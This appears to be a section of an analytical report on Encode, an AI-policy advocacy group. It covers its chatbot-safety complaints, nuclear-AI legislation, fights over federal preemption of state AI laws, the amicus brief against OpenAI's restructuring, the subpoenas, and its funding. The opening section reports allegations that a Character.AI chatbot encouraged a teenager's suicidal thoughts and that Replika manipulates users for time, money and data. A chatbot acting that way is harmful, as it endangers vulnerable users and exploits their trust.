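### Chatbots

Encode's October 2024 statement on the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, mostly summarizes a lawsuit that his mother, Megan Garcia, filed against Character.AI and Google. Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged her son's suicidal thoughts in the days and moments before he took his own life, and that the product was designed to make young users confuse fiction with reality.

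Encode added that Character.AI still hosted popular chatbots that claimed to be "suicide prevention experts" but failed to direct users to professional help. Anyone could check this without waiting for a court to decide what caused Setzer's death, which makes the criticism stronger. Billen's statistic that 60% of the platform's users were under 24 is less useful because it includes young adults and so doesn't show how many minors were at risk.

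In the statement, Encode asked for more transparency in systems that target young users, for companies to put safety first in emotional chatbots, and for immediate investment in prevention. A company could claim to be doing all of this already. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is much more concrete because it sets a 48-hour limit and fines.

The complaint about Replika was better aimed. In January 2025 Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to act against Luka, which makes the companion app, under the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC could do this without a new law if it chose to. According to Billen's summary of the complaint, Replika promised users "an always-available, professional girlfriend and therapist" who would cure their loneliness and treat their mental illness, but was really a "manipulative platform" built to exploit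 them for time, money and personal data.

The first half of that charge is easier to prove, because the FTC can compare a company's advertisements with the evidence for their claims. To prove that the design is unfair, the agency would have to show that the design causes users substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. That is hard to show for an app that some lonely people say they value.

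The complaint's immediate result was an exclusive story in TIME. The FTC doesn't have to act on complaints from outside groups. Luka wasn't among the seven companies it ordered in September 2025 to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Encode says it also helped staff of the House and Senate armed services committees develop key parts of Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section concerns AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. According to Encode, it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans.

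In the headline of its release, Encode described the policy as "Ensuring Human Control". This is too strong, because Section 1638 is a statement of policy that sets no technical test for military systems and no penalty for ignoring it. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

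Encode's description has since become stronger. By August 2026 Encode was saying on its home page that AI "must never compromise nuclear safeguards" and that a launch "must always require positive human action by the President". Congress wrote "should", not "must". Encode also names the president as the person who must act, while the statute covers the human steps that carry out the president's decision, which other people, such as missile crews, would take.

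Gandhi was probably right that there had been no law on the subject before. But the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in these decisions, so Congress was mostly endorsing an existing policy. The law still adds some protection, since a later administration can rewrite a posture review by itself but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

### The ten-year moratorium

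In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode criticized this moratorium in a release applauding a letter from 260 state lawmakers from both parties and every state. It argued that states had protected people where Congress had failed to, and that Americans would lose those protections "with no federal safeguards to take their place". Billen warned of "deepfake pornography" and "AI-driven fraud".

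Deepfake pornography was an odd example, because a federal safeguard against it already existed. Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode had campaigned for, only days before the House passed the moratorium. The argument was much better for fraud and most other uses of AI, where Congress had passed very little. The moratorium also threatened the bill that became SB 53, but Encode didn't mention catastrophic risk in the release, presumably because scams against the elderly were an easier way to win over Republicans.

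The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Spiegelstuff's *Technology States Fight Trump's AI Push* (2025), a blog's copy of a news story, mentions infighting among Republicans over the plan. The vote therefore probably exaggerates how much senators agreed about AI, since some who had wanted preemption presumably joined the majority once it was clear they would lose.

### Later attempts at preemption

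Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws that November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language, which House leaders hoped to put in the annual defence bill. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Some prominent Republicans objected, including Senator Josh Hawley, and the attempt failed.

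Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But pressure can lead states to weaken their laws even if EPIC is right. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

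Congress has been slower to act. In March 2026 the White House asked it to override state laws on developers' liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), a lack of consensus could doom the plan. The most serious attempt came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Encode and the five other groups behind the Massachusetts petition urged Trahan not to cosponsor legislation "banning state AI laws", and reported more than 3,800 signatures at the launch. The petition failed to dissuade her. In June, Trahan and Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year ban on state laws about the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan then became an original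 cosponsor of its successor, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July.

### The case for one national rule

Companies usually defend preemption by saying that a patchwork of state laws is hard to follow. This has some merit, because a frontier model is the same product in every state, and separate reporting deadlines in three states don't make it proportionally safer. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But companies comply with different state laws in many other areas, and so far only California, New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar frontier laws.

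A better argument is that the federal government can do things that a state can't do well. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, but it could challenge the order at a hearing where the secretary had to justify it. The bill also requires independent audits, which Encode failed to get in California. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary on the earlier draft that without a statute, officials may rely on old powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and give companies no due process. These are serious points for anyone who, like Encode, worries mainly about catastrophe.

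In exchange, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI, so the arguments about children and scams that Encode used in 2025 lose much of their force. Public Citizen's Rob Weissman made the argument that still holds. In the release for the Trahan petition, he warned that modest federal rules would "quickly grow stale" while the states could no longer respond. AI changes quickly and Congress rarely legislates on it, so this is a strong reason to leave states some room to act.

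Encode objected in 2025 to losing state laws and getting nothing in return, but it doesn't oppose federal regulation. Sneha Revanur wants Congress to go further than any state has. This implies that Encode would accept losing state laws in exchange for a robust federal standard, though it doesn't specify how robust. It also isn't simply asking for the strictest rule available. When the White House was considering government approval for new models before release, Nathan Calvin told Politico that developers and officials also need to keep monitoring models afterwards.

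By December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law that overrides state AI laws in general, and the politics had shifted in Encode's favour. Democrats will control the House from January, and on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. This would answer most of Encode's objections, but it would remove much of the industry's reason to support the bill, since companies could still face different rules in each state that went further. Somebody would also have to decide which laws count as stricter, which isn't obvious when, for example, one state demands faster incident reports and another demands tougher audits.

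## How far does Encode's work reach, and what criticism has it drawn?

Encode reaches lawmakers and reporters far better than it reaches ordinary readers. Its August 2026 home page gives no subscriber or traffic figures, and its old newsletter had only four listed posts. Sneha Revanur told 80,000 Hours that a thread Nathan Calvin posted on X in October 2025 got 6 million views. Calvin was describing how OpenAI had subpoenaed him, so many people probably read it because of the dispute rather than for Encode's policy ideas. A view on X also means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. Still, Revanur thinks many people in the wider AI world first heard of Encode through the thread.

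### Members, reporters and lawmakers

Encode's membership figures date from its years as a student network. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, reported in October 2023 that Encode had over 600 high-school and college student members. Encode claimed a thousand members in *AI 2030* in May 2024. By December 2024 it had "over 1000 volunteers across 40 countries", according to its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024).

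"Volunteers" is the better word for these unpaid students, who staffed phone banks and taught workshops. None of the figures distinguish people who ran a chapter from those who signed up once and did little. By Encode's own count, its workshops had reached over 15,000 students by April 2023, more than it had members.

Encode cited its network of a thousand volunteers when it told the court that it was "uniquely qualified" to speak for the public interest. Having that many volunteers can't give anyone that authority, and few of them were doing the legal and legislative work by then. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Encode had three full-time employees, not counting Revanur, who was still in college.

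Early press coverage was mostly about Revanur. Politico called her "the Greta Thunberg of AI" in May 2023, and that September TIME put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Reporters now more often contact Calvin or another staff member about a particular bill or company, which is better evidence that Encode matters in those disputes.

Encode's access to lawmakers is the easiest kind of reach to verify. Encode formally sponsored two California bills, and it says it appeared beside Governor Pritzker when he signed the Illinois law. A place at a signing shows that a governor's office wanted to thank Encode, but not how much Encode shaped the law. Adam Billen also runs monthly calls to coordinate opposition to federal preemption, and Revanur says the calls involve hundreds of allies.

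### Who deserves the credit?

In a saved copy of its home page from April 2026, Encode says it "passed" the TAKE IT DOWN Act. By August it had changed this to "helped pass", which is fairer. It is hard to argue that any one group made the difference when dozens supported the act and the House passed it almost unanimously.

Encode hasn't been as careful with the rest of the page. It still uses the heading "Passed first U.S. law on AI in nuclear weapons launch" and says it "defeated" the ten-year moratorium on state laws through a coalition it "built and still run[s]". Revanur was more modest in the interview, saying she was proud that Encode had been able to contribute and naming Americans for Responsible Innovation as an ally in the effort.

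Encode also says it "secured report language" with the Senate's defence appropriations bill for 2026, directing the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to prioritise work on AI reliability and interpretability. Report language is guidance a committee attaches to a bill, and it doesn't bind an agency as a statute does. Encode cites the defence authorisation act as support, but that is a different bill.

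Encode's strongest claim to credit is on SB 53, because legislative records list it as one of three sponsors. Even there, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that a sceptic would call it an easy win because the bill was weaker than SB 1047 and new reasoning models had already made legislators more worried about AI. Revanur accepted much of this, saying that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory" and that the governor's expert group had supplied its "core bones".

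She replied that SB 1047 had helped the second bill pass. During the SB 1047 campaign, Encode had recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors and built a relationship with Senator Wiener's office, and the bill drew so much attention that Governor Newsom said it had created its own weather system. In her view, that attention led him to convene the experts. Her account is plausible, but Wiener and the other sponsors of SB 1047 deserve equal credit.

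Revanur's most specific claim is that Encode kept companies' internal use of their models covered by SB 53. That would be an achievement for such a small group, but the only source for it is Encode. Somebody from Wiener's office or the other side of the negotiations would be a more reliable source. Goldman's headline says only that Encode "worked on" the law, which is about as much as an outsider can say with confidence.

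### The brief against OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and from 2019 ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to hand control of the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, was already suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked the court to block the change.

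Encode filed an amicus brief on 27 December, supporting only that part of Musk's request. Encode began the brief with the public's interest in safe AI and pointed out that Altman had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

The central argument was about legal duties. Under Delaware law, the directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose, which for OpenAI was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits humanity. The directors of a public benefit corporation only have to "balance" the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and owe no duty to the public. Encode thought this weaker duty would also undermine specific promises, such as the one in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came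 close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Encode asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally do that.

Encode finished by arguing that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit shouldn't sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors that money might not mean much after AGI, so in Encode's view no sum could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control.

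The argument about duties is by far the best of these, because it depends on what the law says rather than on how powerful AI becomes. The argument about price makes OpenAI look inconsistent, but it works only if one takes OpenAI's grandest predictions literally. A judge who doubted them would have no reason to call the asset priceless.

Encode also left out the best case for restructuring. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it had changed its structure over time to pursue its mission against "intense competition" from for-profit companies. If OpenAI can't raise enough money and falls behind, its nonprofit board will control a company that no longer matters, and businesses with no charitable duties will build AGI instead. Encode could have responded by citing OpenAI's charter, in which the company says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps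 others to build safe AGI. On that reading, OpenAI doesn't have to build AGI first, though it might not be able to help others much if it falls behind.

In its press release, Encode (2024) quoted two well-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who opposed the restructuring. The judge accepted Encode's brief but later turned down one from former OpenAI employees, according to the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. Its author thinks the timing may explain the difference, since Encode filed before the judge had considered Musk's request and the employees filed after. Getting a brief accepted is not hard, though, and Encode's own lawyers had reminded the judge that courts usually let outsiders file.

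After Musk failed to get his injunction, Encode took its case to the officials who supervise charities. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign that Encode co-led, published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The campaigners wrote that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, but that this was not its mission. Fortune reported that more than 30 people signed, including nine former OpenAI employees. Tyler Whitmer, who had signed the amicus brief as Encode's lawyer, also helped lead the campaign.

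### The subpoena

OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin in August 2025, while Encode was negotiating over SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said little about the bill's connection to the subpoenas until Newsom had signed it, because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. On 10 October he published the thread on X, accusing OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

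Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. He said that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court, that it hadn't fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He also said that subpoenas were routine and that the deputy had called ahead to arrange a time. In September, Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, had asked more pointedly whether the donors behind OpenAI's critics owned shares in its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes her accusing the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

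Calvin answered that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Encode formally objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection, but Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges before the deadline for gathering evidence.

Kwon also published the list of documents OpenAI had requested, but it did little to help his case. The blogger thezvi, who sides strongly with Encode, reproduces all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Most concern Musk, Meta or a bid to buy OpenAI, but one is for all of Encode's funding sources, another for everything it had about OpenAI's governance, and another for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

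OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk. He was suing the company while running a competitor, and Encode had taken his side on one issue. Encode had told the court that nobody except itself and its lawyers had paid for the brief, but that statement didn't cover who funds Encode. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend. Kwon said the word "all" in the request was standard language that lawyers expect to narrow later, and that OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill. Yet OpenAI had written to Newsom asking that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key parts of the law. OpenAI was therefore demanding a sponsor's private messages about a bill it was lobbying over. Revanur says Encode worried that its conversations with legislators would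 leak.

OpenAI's explanation also doesn't cover the other groups it subpoenaed. The Midas Project, a small watchdog in Oklahoma, hadn't filed anything in Musk's case, but its founder got a similar demand at his door. Kwon said the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which would make almost any critic of the plan a suspect. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suspected that another group had ties to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the company had named it after the street.

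None of this proves that OpenAI's executives set out to frighten Encode. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom thezvi quotes, thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Small groups would have found the demands costly and frightening either way. Some of the sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

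### How the dispute ended

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) for Encode. The campaigners still thought the result went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. The table lists the main changes they describe.

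| Issue | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | At best, balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Consider only the mission in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power | That of a minority shareholder | Can halt the release of a model; appoints the company's directors and can fire them |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival | Not mentioned | Kept as part of the charter, but not in the certificate of incorporation |
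| Nonprofit's share | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26% |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Not mentioned | None |

The first two changes address much of Encode's brief. They may be weaker in practice, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board and would have to overrule their own decisions. Measuring the nonprofit's share in dollars exaggerates its growth, since OpenAI's value also rose a great deal that year.

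Encode says on its home page that it "improved the outcome" of the conversion. It probably helped, but the attorneys general had the legal power and did the bargaining, and both were already looking into the plan when the open letter arrived. The campaigners thanked former OpenAI employees and a separate coalition, EyesOnOpenAI. Only an account from one of the attorneys general's offices would show which concessions, if any, came from Encode's arguments.

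Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory but the judge accepted it. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk vowed to appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The verdict therefore doesn't count for or against Encode's brief, which concerned whether the restructuring was in the public interest.

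A few days later, Qureshi asked Revanur whether Encode had been too soft on OpenAI. After Calvin's thread, Revanur had posted a statement that called OpenAI's worries about collusion reasonable and said people criticized the company "disproportionately". Qureshi thought it read like appeasement. Revanur said she had wanted to expose one incident, which she considered well below the standard OpenAI should meet, without making it impossible to work together later. Encode was going to meet the company's lobbyists in every state where it backed a bill.

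Revanur feels that OpenAI's support for the Illinois law has since vindicated her. It's hard to tell whether it has, because she gives several other reasons for the company's change of position. Calvin's very public complaint may have influenced OpenAI as much as her restraint did. She remembers the support of OpenAI's own employees as the most striking part of the episode.

### Donors, danger and civil rights

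Kwon's complaint about Encode's funding is partly right. Encode names seven donors on its home page, including the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, and two prominent funders of AI risk work, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But it introduces them with "such as", so the list isn't complete, and it gives no amounts or dates. The list also omits the Omidyar Network, which InfluenceWatch identifies as Encode's main early funder.

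Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or "executives at top AI companies". This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest for a group that lobbies on AI, but the rule doesn't mention investors, so O'Leary's question about donors with shares in OpenAI's competitors remains unanswered. Encode could resolve most of these concerns by publishing a full list of donors and the amounts they gave. Some donors would object, and they have a right to privacy, but Encode asks AI companies for transparency and would be more persuasive if it disclosed more about its own funding.

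Funding from the AI safety movement gives Encode a reason to keep catastrophic risk a high priority, but it doesn't show that donors dictate Encode's positions. Revanur's account of how ChatGPT changed her mind explains Encode's interest in that risk at least as well as donor influence does.

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules amount to regulatory capture, protecting big companies from smaller competitors. Revanur gave the charge a little support in Encode's case when she called it "incredibly effective" to take a practice that a couple of AI companies already follow voluntarily and write it into law for the whole industry. Companies that already follow the practice will spend little to comply with such a law. But SB 53 places its main duties only on the largest developers, which counts against the charge.

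Whether Encode exaggerates the danger depends on the document. In the amicus brief, it cited a poll in which 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The pollster, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, also campaigns for AI policy, and a poll can show only that people are worried. But Encode added that people can want safe AI without believing in a risk of extinction, and its legal argument didn't depend on that risk.

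InfluenceWatch's hostile profile comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates left-leaning nonprofits. The profile calls Encode Justice a coalition for the "governance and censorship" of AI, and emphasises its left-leaning funder and Revanur's internship with Cori Bush, a Democratic member of Congress. Nothing else in the profile supports the word "censorship", since the demands it lists are for audits, transparency and limits on surveillance. It also describes the group as it was in 2023, before Encode began working with conservative organisations on deepfakes and preemption. Civil liberties groups have since made a much better censorship argument against the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules. Revanur says Calvin now checks the child-safety bills that partners bring to Encode for their effect on free speech.

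The profile is more useful as a record of what Encode has stopped doing. In 2021 its students joined the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts in a week of action against facial recognition in schools, and they later planned to lobby for a federal bill on discriminatory algorithms. None of the eight "recent wins" on the August 2026 home page is about discrimination or police surveillance. A student who joined to fight biased algorithms could fairly complain that Encode had dropped that cause. Encode could reasonably reply that larger civil-rights groups already work on it and that ten people have to specialise, although it used to tell others that they didn't have to choose between causes.
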